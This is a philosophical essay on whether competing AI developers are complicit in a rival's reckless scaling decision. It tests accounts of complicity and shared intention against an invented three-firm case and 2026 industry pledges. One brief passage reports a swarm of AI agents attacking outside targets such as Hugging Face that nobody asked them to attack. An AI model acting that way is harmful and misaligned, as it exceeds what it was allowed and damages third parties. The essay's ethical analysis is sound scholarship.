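# Complicity among competing AI developers who share no common intention

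## What complicity means, and the case of rival AI developers

An agent is complicit when it is involved in a wrong that another agent commits and has to answer for that involvement. Someone who lends a car to a friend, knowing that the friend means to rob a bank with it, is complicit in the robbery. Most people and most legal systems would hold that the lender has something to answer for, even though the lender never enters the bank and may see none of the money. The robber is the principal, the agent who commits the wrong, and the lender is the secondary agent, the one whose complicity is in question.

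Philosophers disagree about what the involvement has to consist of. Christopher Kutz requires an intention to take part in what a group does together. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin require a contribution that the secondary agent makes knowingly, whatever that agent hopes will come of it. The two accounts lead to much the same verdict in many everyday cases, but they may not for business rivals, because a company can knowingly help a competitor's project while wanting it to fail. The companies that build the most powerful AI systems are arguably in this position towards one another.

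Complicity differs from joint wrongdoing, in which several agents commit a wrong together as principals. If two people rob the bank, one pointing the gun while the other empties the tills, each is responsible for the robbery as a principal, and we don't need the idea of complicity to explain why. Complicity also differs from merely causing harm. The dealer who sold the lender the car three years earlier contributed causally to the robbery, but knew nothing of it and did nothing wrong. A driver who carelessly knocks down a cyclist is responsible for the injury but not complicit in it, because there is no other wrongdoer.

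Failing to object is harder to distinguish from complicity. A person who overhears the robbers' plan and keeps quiet may neglect a duty to warn the bank, but silence alone does not make that person part of the robbery. The distinction is less clear when the silent party has the power to stop the wrong, or when the principal counts on the silence. A bank guard who looks away is closer to complicity than someone who only overhears the plan. A developer that watches a rival cut corners and does not protest is, so far, in the same position as the person who overhears. To call it complicit, a critic has to point to something it did or to a special duty it neglected.

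The wrong at issue among AI developers is a reckless scaling decision. A scaling decision is a company's decision to train or release a more powerful AI system, with more computing power or with more of the research automated. An agent is reckless when it consciously runs a substantial risk to others that it cannot justify. A driver who fails to notice a red light is negligent rather than reckless, because the driver is unaware of the risk. A surgeon who attempts a dangerous but necessary operation is aware of the risk but can justify it, and so is not reckless either. Recklessness does not require actual harm. A driver who races through a school zone wrongs the children there even if all of them get home safely, and a scaling decision can likewise be reckless whether or not a disaster follows.

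People disagree about whether a given company's decisions are reckless, and the charge of complicity depends on whether they are. If Birch's decision is justified, it is not a wrong that Alder could be complicit in.

A company can be a principal or a secondary agent. It has procedures for gathering information, choosing a plan and correcting it, and the outcome often differs from what any one of its directors would have chosen alone. It therefore makes sense to speak of what the company knows and intends, and to demand reasons from the company itself, as courts do in cases against corporations.

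An employee's complicity in their own firm's conduct is a separate question from complicity among rival firms. An engineer who helps to train a model is paid to help carry out the firm's plan, but the firm shares no such plan with its competitors.

### The three-firm case

This example uses invented companies to avoid disputes about real ones. Alder, an AI developer, releases a strong new model. Birch, its closest competitor, responds by cutting the scheduled safety testing of its own next model from twelve weeks to five and enlarging its next training run. Cedar, which has never built such models, sees how much the other two earn from them and enters the market.

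The three developers have no agreement, open or tacit. Each wants to win and would be glad to see the others fall behind. Each foresees how the others will react. When Alder set its release date, its managers expected Birch to hurry, and neither company was surprised by a newcomer. Suppose too that Birch's decision is reckless. Alder's own model may still be safe.

The case raises two questions that discussions of an "AI race" often conflate. The first is whether Alder is complicit in Birch's decision. This question concerns a single wrong with an identifiable principal, and the answer depends on what Alder did, knew and wanted in relation to that wrong. The same question can be asked about other decisions, such as whether Birch is complicit in what Alder does next. The second question is whether all three companies are responsible for the total danger their decisions create. No single company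 creates that danger, and it could be grave even if each decision were tolerable on its own.

A developer can add to the overall danger without being complicit in a rival's decision, and the reverse is also possible. Cedar entered after Birch had cut its testing and did nothing to bring the cut about, so it is hard to see how Cedar could be complicit in it, but Cedar's models still add to the overall danger. Alder might be complicit in Birch's decision even if Birch's training run failed and the overall danger hardly grew.

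### What the real companies said and promised in 2026

The companies in the example have foresight by assumption. For the real companies, the public record, most of it from the second half of 2026, provides evidence about what they knew of the pressure they put on one another.

In July, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement with 1,171 signatories, according to its web page. They warned that the companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included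 OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei.

The signatories asked for the means to slow down, and employees' signatures did not commit any company to doing so. The statement is still some evidence of what developers knew. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, said he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. After July 2026, any large developer would find it difficult to claim that it had not noticed the competitive pressure, or that it believed its rivals had not.

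According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording and that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace development.

That article's headline refers to the prisoner's dilemma, the model that commentators most often apply to the companies. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two parties does better by pursuing its own advantage, whatever the other does, but when both do so, they end up worse off than if both had held back. The table shows the dilemma for Alder and Birch, where "racing" means releasing sooner and testing less. Alder's number comes first, and a higher number is better for that company.

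| | Birch holds back | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Alder races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Birch holds back, Alder gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If Birch races, Alder gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. Alder gets more by racing either way, and the same reasoning applies to Birch. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

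The payoffs in the table measure only what the companies gain and lose. They omit the risk to the people a badly tested model would endanger, and that risk is what makes a scaling decision reckless. A company in a prisoner's dilemma can cite the payoffs to explain why it races, but they don't establish whether it is justified in putting outsiders at risk.

The model also fits the three-firm case less well than it first appears to. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, Birch races whatever Alder does, so Alder's racing lowers Birch's payoff without changing its choice. But if a company racing alone fears an accident enough to make the prize less attractive, each 4 in the table might become 2.5. Each company then does best by matching the other's choice to race or hold back. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Here Alder's choice can change Birch's, which makes it much easier to defend the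 claim that Alder contributed to Birch's decision.

It is not obvious which game the real companies are playing. Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, says in the Council's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (September 2026) that the companies appear to see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. He adds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other would not exploit the slowdown. This second remark points towards the assurance game, because in a strict prisoner's dilemma a company that felt sure of its rival's restraint would have even more to gain by racing.

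Martin was speaking just after Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) had brought the subject to wide attention. In it, Amodei argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. His first reason was that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which had made progress drastically faster since the summer. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei himself wrote that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, "while building it too fast is reckless".

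Amodei's plan had three steps, which would bind different parties. The first was to give outside evaluators ongoing access to a company's work, much like that of its employees, so that they could check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of these measures would need government support because of legal obstacles, of which antitrust law was the most disputed. The third was coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic's unilateral promise was therefore to allow inspection, while the limits on speed belonged to the steps that required other parties. Amodei also made clear that pacing did not mean halting training.

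According to the Council on Foreign Relations, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day. Altman and Elon Musk, who heads xAI, were among those who called for a slowdown. In an earlier public comment on the July statement, the Google scientist Stephanie Chan had named Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, among the leaders who supported the ability to slow down.

These were endorsements of a joint slowdown, which a developer can support while refusing to slow down alone. Axios reported that Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He also delayed the company's stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". But Basu (2026) noted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at the same time. The pause and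 the delay are real concessions, but neither is a commitment about how fast to build the next model.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump also signed. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*, "super intelligence" here means AI in general; it is the president's preferred name for the technology.

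The text, which carries the heading "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", asks each company to set up four layers of controls and audits. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes it at some length. Companies are to:

- monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not break into other systems;
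- empower an internal team to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any faults;
- engage an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same thing;
- designate an independent committee of the board to oversee the whole arrangement.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update standards and best practices, and acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

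Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The first deadlines were set in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. Stan lists SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, in place of xAI, which the September reports named. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors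 have no deadline for finishing their work.

None of the four layers limits the size of a training run, restricts how quickly one model may follow another, or sets a minimum period of testing. Birch could sign the accord, set up every team and committee it describes, and still cut its testing from twelve weeks to five. The accord also assigns responsibility to each company separately. Its signatories declared that every company is "responsible for developing its own technology safely", so the four layers cover a company's own models but not what its release may lead another company to do.

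Huang told reporters that the developers were "moving together as one". The six had agreed to audit themselves and to keep talking about standards. They had not agreed with one another to train faster, and they kept competing as before.

Duball also relays a *New York Times* report that bears on Birch's decision. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, OpenAI executives had called for faster testing of a model, and the company ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face breach. If the report is right, shortened or hurried testing happens outside philosophers' examples. However, Duball's summary contains nothing that traces the haste to a particular release by a particular rival, and a charge of complicity against the rival would need that link.

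By November, Anthropic had begun to work with embedded evaluators. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following the principles voluntarily and hoped to formalise them over time. He still considered a stop or pause infeasible and undesirable.

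In the essay, Amodei also defends Anthropic's place at the front as part of a "race to the top", in which a leading company draws others towards safer practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises this strategy for also drawing them towards superintelligence. Amodei himself grants that "being ahead also accelerates the field". This admission matters more for complicity than any of the pledges, because the head of a company in something like Alder's position is acknowledging the foresight that the three-firm case ascribes to Alder.

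## Kutz's account: intending to take part in a collective act

Kutz (2000) begins *Complicity* with two principles that most people apply without noticing. The first, the Individual Difference Principle, is that people are accountable for a harm only if their actions made a difference to whether it happened. The second, the Control Principle, is that people are accountable only for events they could have brought about or prevented. People rely on these principles when they excuse themselves by saying "it would have happened anyway" or "there was nothing I could have done." Kutz also describes an Autonomy Principle, that people are not accountable for what another agent does unless they induced or forced that agent to do it.

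Kutz uses "accountable" broadly. A person is accountable for a wrong when some response to it is fitting, such as a victim's resentment, a demand for repair or the person's own guilt. Which response is fitting depends on who is responding. For instance, a bystander cannot forgive on the victim's behalf. Someone can therefore be accountable for a wrong without deserving much blame for it.

The principles give sensible verdicts for people acting alone but create a problem for large groups. Under them, if no member of a group makes a difference to the harm, no member is accountable for it, and since the group consists only of its members, nobody is accountable. Kutz calls this result "the disappearance of individual accountability" in the book's fourth chapter, *Moral Accountability and Collective Action*.

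### The Dresden bombing

Kutz's main example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in February 1945, in which at least 1,000 planes and 8,000 airmen took part. The bombing killed about 25,000 civilians, according to Hormio's (2017) dissertation *Marginal participation, complicity, and agnotology*, which applies Kutz's ideas to climate change.

Kutz regards the raid as a great wrong, but he argues that no single airman made a difference to it. If one crew had stayed at home, the bombs would have fallen in a slightly different pattern and the city would still have burned. Each of the 8,000 men who carried out the raid, unlike the commanders who ordered it, could truthfully tell a survivor that he had no power to prevent the firestorm. If this excuses one of them, it excuses them all.

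One man's absence would not have altered the scale of the death and suffering, which made the raid so terrible. Kutz therefore calls the event normatively overdetermined, whether or not it was causally overdetermined. He accepts that every bomb did some damage and that, on a precise enough description, each man helped to cause the exact pattern of the fires. John Gardner, reviewing the book in *Ethics*, thought that Kutz gave causation too little attention.

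Kutz chose Dresden as his example, rather than the Nazi crimes or the Rwandan genocide, because the killers' malice in those cases is enough to condemn them without a theory of collective action. Most of the airmen took part because of obedience and circumstance. In later statements and interviews, some were indifferent to the bombing, some thought it a necessary evil and some regretted it. Kutz observes that when they felt accountable, it was for what they had done together rather than for any difference they had made as individuals.

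Kutz finds that the standard moral theories do little better than common sense. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, would say that one airman's refusal achieves nothing. A Kantian asks whether everyone could act on the airman's maxim, the principle behind his act. The maxim "I will take part, because my part makes no difference" passes this test easily, since the more people join in, the less each one's part matters. Kutz repairs the test by putting the whole raid into the maxim, so that the airman wills "our bombing the city, partly through me". If everyone firebombed cities, no one could act effectively at all, so an airman who wills such a world contradicts himself. The repair depends on treating the collective act as part of what each airman intends, and Kutz builds his own principle on the same idea.

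### The Complicity Principle

Under the Complicity Principle, a person's intentional participation in a wrong others do or a harm others cause makes it fair to hold that person accountable. This participation is the basis of accountability. The object of accountability, what the person is accountable for, is the harm or wrong that the participants do together, "independently of the actual difference I make".

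A small example shows why he separates the halves. If I tell my little brother to hit you, I am accountable for his blow, but on the basis of something that I did, namely telling him. Kutz insists that the basis must always be a fact about the individual, because holding people to account merely for what others have done fails to treat them as distinct persons. The object can be collective. Each airman is accountable for the firestorm, and what makes him so is his own intention to play a part in the raid. (Kutz uses "complicity" for this case too, although the airmen are principals in a joint wrong rather than secondary agents in someone else's.)

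Kutz's account depends on his definition of a participatory intention, which is an intention to do my part of a collective act. My part is the task I ought to perform if we are to reach a shared goal. The intention has two components, my individual role and our collective end. People act collectively when each has such an intention and their ideas of the end sufficiently overlap.

Kutz deliberately sets low requirements. The participants need no agreement. If rain interrupts our picnic, I grab the sandwiches hoping that you will take the drinks and the blanket, and you do, then we have saved the picnic together without consulting each other. Participants also need not watch and adjust to one another. Two friends who water a third friend's plants, one on Mondays and one on Fridays, cooperate even if they don't communicate during the week. The intention to take part need not be conscious. An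 IBM employee who wears a dark suit to fit in with the firm's culture, and would have worn jeans at Apple, has this intention even if he never thinks about it.

Participants also don't have to want the collective act to succeed. Kutz imagines a neurologist whom a dictator's aides summon after the dictator has a stroke. He secretly sides with the dissidents and hopes the drug will fail, but he gives the right one out of professional duty. He still takes part in the effort to save the dictator, because he knows that giving the drug is his part in it.

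Finally, the participant must do the task as a way of contributing to the collective end. Kutz puts this as a counterfactual: if I did not believe that my act was a way of contributing, I would do something else. He also expects participants to be open to acting together, at least in the sense that they would not change their plans if the others discovered them. His example is Spy and Counterspy, who secretly follow each other's movements and so end up on the same plane to Chicago. They have not gone to Chicago together, even though each chose the flight because of the other.

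Other theorists of shared intention, such as Michael Bratman and Margaret Gilbert, require more mutual responsiveness or commitment than Kutz does. His reason for requiring less is mainly moral. Criminal organisations deliberately keep their members ignorant of one another's work, and those members would escape responsibility under a theory that required close interaction.

### What each participant answers for

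Gilbert reviewed the book in *Collective Wrongdoing* (2002) and complained that it was unclear what any one airman was to blame for. It seems false that he was to blame for the destruction of Dresden, since no one airman destroyed the city. If he was to blame only for taking part in destroying it, Gilbert finds this so easy to accept that it hardly needs a theory. Hormio agrees that he was to blame only for taking part, but denies that this is obvious. People do excuse themselves from taking part in collective harms on the ground that their part was negligible, and some philosophers defend this excuse in the case of climate change. Hormio is right, because the excuse, if it works, also clears people of blame for taking part.

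Tracy Isaacs raised the related worry that a clerk in a murderous organisation would be as responsible as its leader, since everyone with a participatory intention meets the same condition. Kutz had anticipated something like this in his fifth chapter, *Complicitous Accountability*, where he treats the intention as a "threshold condition". Whoever meets it is accountable in some form, and the form depends on the person's position. His example is a manufacturer that sells land mines to poor countries at war. A vice-president sells the mines, an engineer designs control modules that he has reason to believe go into them, and a clerk ships both mines and blenders. All three are accountable to the victims, the vice-president most of all.

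Kutz describes the vice-president as being at the core of the company's activity and the others as nearer the edge, but this gives little basis for measuring how central each person is. In *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing*, Lawson (2011) measures this by how far a person's role forces them to treat the collective outcome as worthwhile in itself, by aiming at it, choosing means to it and checking whether it has come about. The vice-president cannot do her job without treating the sale of mines in this way, even if she privately cares only about her salary, while the clerk can almost ignore it. Lawson argues that causal contribution would be a poor substitute because the company needs its shipping clerk as much as its vice-president. He does use it at a second stage, to compare people who play the same kind of role.

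Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, raises a different objection, about people who sincerely deny having the intention. Kutz discusses Miriam, a pacifist whose university laboratory does weapons-related research with military funding, and who insists that she only works in the lab. He replies that she cannot psychologically sustain this description, given what she does all day. Pauer-Studer points out that some people sustain such descriptions without difficulty. She would ask instead whether the description is coherent given the rules and aims of the person's organisation. This test handles employees better, but it presupposes an organisation with rules and aims of its own. Companies do not belong to such an organisation merely by competing, so the amendment does not bring them within Kutz's principle.

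### Applying the principle to the three firms

To show that Alder is complicit in Birch's shortened testing and larger training run, a critic who relies on Kutz's principle needs four premises.

1. Birch's decision is a wrong.
2. Alder and Birch take part in a collective act, and Birch's decision belongs to that act or follows from it.
3. Alder released its model intending to do its part in that act.
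4. Anyone who intentionally takes part in a wrong is accountable for it, whatever difference their part made.

The example assumes that Birch's decision is wrong, and the final premise is the Complicity Principle itself. The argument fails at the premise about Alder's intention. Alder released its model to win customers. If its managers had learned that Birch would ignore the release and keep to its twelve weeks of testing, they would still have released the model, and with more confidence. Alder did not set out to hurry Birch, either as an end in itself or for the sake of anything the two were doing together. Since Kutz explains collective acts in terms of the intentions of those who take part in them, the claim that there is a collective act here also fails.

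Alder's managers expected Birch to hurry, but their foresight does not make the argument work. Kutz holds participants accountable for harmful side effects only when those effects come from something they do together. Spy and Counterspy also predicted each other's moves, but that did not make their two journeys a joint one.

The result would change if the companies shared a project. If Alder and Birch jointly paid for a campaign against compulsory testing periods, each would have a participatory intention towards the campaign and would be accountable for its foreseeable results, even if the other's money alone would have been enough. Similarly, the signatories of the White House Accord agreed to meet and update common standards. If they knowingly settled on standards that were too weak, every company that took part would be accountable for them. This does not apply to a decision that Birch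 makes alone to beat Alder. Rivals can still share a project, since Kutz counts a game of chess as collective action. Whether an AI race is enough like a game depends on what rivals must have in common to be playing one.

### Facilitation and unstructured harms

Kutz knew that his principle would not cover cases like this one, and he devotes the sixth chapter, *Problematic Accountability*, to them. One kind is facilitation, in which someone aids another's wrong without intentionally promoting it. A gun merchant, for example, wants the sale but has no stake in any crime that may follow. He calls the other kind unstructured collective harms, which result from what many people do without acting in concert. His chief example is pollution. Motorists who damage the atmosphere do not drive in order to take part in damaging it, so the Complicity Principle does not apply to them.

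Someone who did not participate in a wrong can still be accountable in other ways. Kutz's general theory recognises three kinds of reason for holding people to account: how they conduct themselves towards others, what they cause, and what their actions show about their character. A merchant who does not care what buyers do with the guns shows indifference to other people's lives, and can be held accountable for that attitude without having joined in anyone's crime. The same reasoning could apply to Alder if its managers gave no thought to the people whom a badly tested model from Birch might endanger. Alder would then be accountable for its own indifference, but not for Birch's decision.

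Kutz wants more than this because he thinks the larger harm lies in what the merchants do as a trade. He describes the culpable agent as the whole set of sellers who are routinely indifferent to the violence their business contributes to. They share trade networks, lobbying efforts and manufacturing standards, as well as the belief that selling such weapons is permissible. He calls the basis for holding each seller accountable "quasi-participatory" because they are keeping up a way of life together rather than contributing to a specific project. Drivers are in the same position. They rely on the same roads and cheap fuel, support the policies that provide them, and encourage one another to treat distant harms as nobody's concern. Kutz argues that drivers look to their victims like participants in a common venture, however they see themselves.

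Kutz also appeals to character. People who take no interest in their part in a collective harm invite the suspicion that they would be just as indifferent if their part made a difference. Someone who refuses to take part shows respect for the victims' lives even when the refusal changes nothing. Kutz thinks some people may require such a refusal of themselves, especially where it burdens them little compared with the harm, but he does not make it a strict demand.

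The duties that follow are correspondingly modest. Kutz's example is a driver whose car releases chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that destroy the ozone layer. The driver has no direct duty to change his behavior, because his own emissions do no noticeable harm to anyone. But the drivers together do have such a duty, so each has a duty to comply with a scheme that coordinates their efforts.

### Motorists and AI companies

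In some respects this part of the theory suits a handful of AI companies better than motorists. Hormio estimates that about a billion people are complicit in climate change, which makes it hard for anyone to feel singled out. A victim of a badly tested model could name the leading developers from memory. Like firms in the gun trade, these developers also have common standards to discuss and common interests to defend. Kutz concedes that drivers seldom see themselves as members of a group that does harm, but he hopes that reflection will lead them to do so. The developers are closer to seeing themselves this way, since many of their staff and leaders have publicly described the competitive pressure they all face.

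Kutz's quasi-participatory ground fits the case badly in other respects. He designed it for people whose individual contributions make no significant difference, but Alder's may well make one, since in the example Birch cut its testing in response to Alder's release. Treating Alder as one motorist in a traffic jam would understate what it did and give it an excuse that the facts do not support.

Kutz's appeal to symbolic refusal also fits AI developers poorly. A motorist who gives up driving makes a gesture and sacrifices little. A leading developer that stops training new models gives up a large part of its business and may change what every other developer does, for better or worse. It has to justify its choice by those effects, which matter far more than what the choice expresses about its character.

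The duty to comply with a coordination scheme carries over to AI developers more easily, but it needs strengthening. It makes sense to ask drivers only to comply with an international agreement on CFCs, since no driver can set one up. But half a dozen companies can begin negotiating limits among themselves, as far as antitrust law allows, and can ask governments for the rest. If they have a collective duty to reduce the danger, each has reason to help create a scheme, and waiting for someone else to propose one would not be enough. This goes beyond what Kutz says about drivers, though it seems to be in the same spirit.

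Where quasi-participation fits well, it can make Alder, Birch and Cedar accountable for the total danger their industry creates, but it still does not make Alder complicit in Birch's particular decision, because it ties each company to the shared way of doing business and not to any one competitor's acts.

The quasi-participatory ground may also be unsound. Holly Lawford-Smith has argued that Kutz's account cannot explain consumers' complicity in labour abuses abroad, since nobody goes shopping intending to join a collective failure to resist them. Hormio replies that this objection overlooks the quasi-participatory ground, on which it is enough that people intend to live as consumers and can foresee the harm. But Hormio also admits that the notion can look ad hoc at first, and the reply does not wholly remove that impression. A participatory intention was supposed to link a person to a collective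 end. Without that end, it is less clear what the intention adds to foresight.

Francis (2020), in *Responsibility for Climate Change*, makes this notion more specific. On his version, people are accountable for the results of a group's behaviour when they identify with that behaviour and see themselves as taking part in collective action, even if nobody coordinates it. A developer that thinks of itself as advancing the field along with its competitors would meet this condition, but one that sees them only as obstacles would not, although it might increase the danger just as much. This is awkward, because a company would be less accountable the more single-mindedly it raced.

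### Lawson's expansion

Lawson avoids the awkwardness by dropping the requirement of a participatory intention. He thinks Kutz was wrong to define collective action first and then ask who is responsible for it. Lawson would start with the moral problem, which is a mismatch between the wrong a group does and what we can blame any one member for. If three people each stab a man, and he dies only because of the three wounds together, they have killed him, though none of them inflicted a fatal wound. Lawson finds the same mismatch among motorists, whose emissions are harmless one car at a time, so a theory that explains only the stabbing is incomplete.

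Lawson's Modified Complicity Principle keeps Kutz's object but replaces the basis. On the new basis, people answer for one another's conduct if each knowingly adds to a harm that their contributions produce together. Each contributor has to recognise that they are contributing to a harm and that others are contributing to the same one, but nobody has to aim at the outcome. Lawson considers including people who merely ought to know, but leaves them out because it is hard to say how much people must find out about the remote effects of what they do.

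Lawson argues against Kutz that people's own view of what they are doing should not determine what they are accountable for. Kutz excluded polluters partly because the damage is so remote from how they think of their actions. Lawson answers that once a driver recognises the damage, we may describe her driving as a contribution to it, however she describes it herself. This seems right, and it applies more strongly to companies that employ people to anticipate their competitors. Alder could hardly defend itself by saying that it thought of the release only as a product launch.

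The case against the three firms is easy to make under the modified principle, because each knows that its models add to a danger that the others' models also add to. But Lawson writes of harmful outcomes, and a reckless decision may harm nobody, so the principle would have to be adjusted to count the risk itself as the outcome.

The principle is now too broad. Cedar had no influence on Birch's shortened testing, but it knowingly adds to the same danger, so the principle as worded makes it accountable for what Birch did. Even if Cedar shares responsibility for the overall danger, it is hard to believe that it must answer for a decision Birch made before Cedar became a competitor. The principle needs a link between the secondary agent and the particular wrong, and a common outcome is not enough.

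Lawson answers the charge that his account counts too many people as complicit by saying that remote contributors are blameworthy only to a very small degree, and that ordinary circumstances can justify what they do. A clerk with a family and few other jobs to choose from has little to apologise for, and neither has someone who lives where it is nearly impossible to manage without a car. This is reasonable for clerks and drivers, but his way of measuring degrees of responsibility causes a new problem for companies. He measures responsibility by how far a contribution commits the contributor to treating the collective outcome as worthwhile in itself, and says that the measure works for foreseen outcomes as well as for goals. Alder does not treat Birch's haste, or the danger to the public, as worthwhile in itself, and would be better off without either. By that measure Alder has almost no responsibility,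 however much its release did to bring about Birch's decision and however clearly its managers foresaw it.

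## Whether competitors in a race share an intention

Kutz's principle did not apply to Alder because Alder did not release its model as its part in a joint activity with Birch. But his is only one account of acting together, and rival developers might share an intention under another. If they do, each developer may be accountable for what the others do in the race.

An example from John Searle's *Collective Intentions and Actions* (1990) shows what these accounts try to explain. People are sitting in a park when it starts to rain, and they all run to the same shelter. On another day, the same people make the same movements as dancers in an outdoor ballet. Ludwig (2007) observes in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior* that the difference must lie in their intentions or related attitudes, because everything else is the same. A person escaping the rain intends only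 to reach the shelter, while a dancer intends to run there as part of the troupe's performance.

### Searle's graduates and prizefighters

Searle calls the dancer's attitude a we-intention. He holds that it is primitive, meaning that it cannot be reduced to a set of "I intend" intentions, even combined with beliefs about what others intend.

One of his arguments concerns a business school class that has learned Adam Smith's theory of the invisible hand, on which people who pursue their own gain benefit society without meaning to. On graduating, each student intends to get rich, believes that this is the best way to help humanity, and knows that the others think the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, the graduates seem to satisfy a definition that Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller proposed. Each intends to do their part in helping humanity, and believes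 that the conditions for success are in place and that the whole class believes so too. But they go out and compete, and it is implausible that they are acting together.

In a second version, the graduates meet on graduation day and make a pact to help humanity by each pursuing their own selfish interests. They may then work exactly as the graduates in the first version do. Searle holds that these graduates, unlike the first group, have a collective intention, because each goes into business as a contribution to a shared effort. A graduate who left business for a monastery would break a commitment to the class only in the second version.

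AI executives who believe that building the technology benefits everyone resemble the graduates who made no pact. In his second essay on pacing, Amodei compares the "race to the top" to Smith's invisible hand because its effects are often implicit and decentralised. He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

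Here one company deliberately changes what its rivals do, which goes further than anything Searle's graduates attempt, but the company still doesn't have a we-intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013) credits the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars with seeing that someone who sets out to influence others to do what is needed is still planning from a single point of view. A company can therefore steer its competitors without acting jointly with them.

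Searle's example of prizefighters challenges the assumption that rivals share no intention. Each boxer tries to hurt the other, but they cooperate in having the fight. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), Searle contrasts them with a man who creeps up on another in an alley and beats him. Those two men don't cooperate at any level. Hostility between two companies therefore doesn't prove that they share no intention, because they might be cooperating in the contest itself.

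### Bratman's interlocking plans

Michael Bratman thinks that ordinary individual intentions are enough, provided that they interlock. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* builds up his conditions step by step. For Alder and Birch to share an intention to do something, call it J, these would have to hold:

1. Alder intends that the two of them do J, and Birch intends the same.
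2. Each intends that they do J because of both of those intentions, and by way of plans that mesh.
3. All this is common knowledge between them.

Plans mesh when they can all be carried out. If I plan to paint our house green all over and you plan to paint it purple all over, and neither of us will compromise, we don't share an intention to paint it.

These conditions do not require a promise. Bratman borrows David Hume's example of two people who row a boat together without having promised each other anything. The participants can also have different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that politicians from rival parties can pass a law together even if each side finds the other's reasons unacceptable. Bratman does restrict his theory to "modest sociality", which *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (2008) defines as small-scale activity in which nobody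 has authority over the others. This restriction does not exclude half a dozen companies, since they are few enough and none is in charge of the rest.

It is hard to find a J that the two companies intend to do together. Suppose J is building superhuman AI. Alder intends to build it itself and does not intend that Birch succeed. Their plans don't mesh either, since both companies plan to be first. This conflict alone doesn't settle the question, because two chess players also have plans that cannot both succeed, and Bratman accepts that competitive games call for a qualification. But except for who wins, chess players' plans fit together on everything, including whose turn it is to move. Nothing requires Alder to fit its plans to Birch's in this way.

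Alder and Birch don't share an intention merely because each constantly adjusts to the other and knows the other does the same. Gold and Sugden (2007) explain why in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency*, using a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the table for Alder and Birch. Two people decide how much to take from a renewable resource, such as fish in the sea. Both take too much, and the stock collapses. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is the best reply to the other's. Each acts intentionally and correctly predicts what the other will do, but neither intends that "we" exhaust the fishery.

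Gold and Sugden think that Bratman's core conditions, read literally, do not easily exclude some equilibria of this kind. A further condition of his does exclude them, because it requires that each participant would help the other in at least some circumstances if a new problem arose. A chess player will wait while an opponent looks for a dropped piece, but Alder would not postpone its release while Birch repaired a data centre.

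The OpenAI Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), commits the company to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to assist it instead. This is roughly the readiness to help that Bratman has in mind. But OpenAI made this commitment alone, and it applies only to careful rivals, so it could not be the basis of a shared intention to be reckless.

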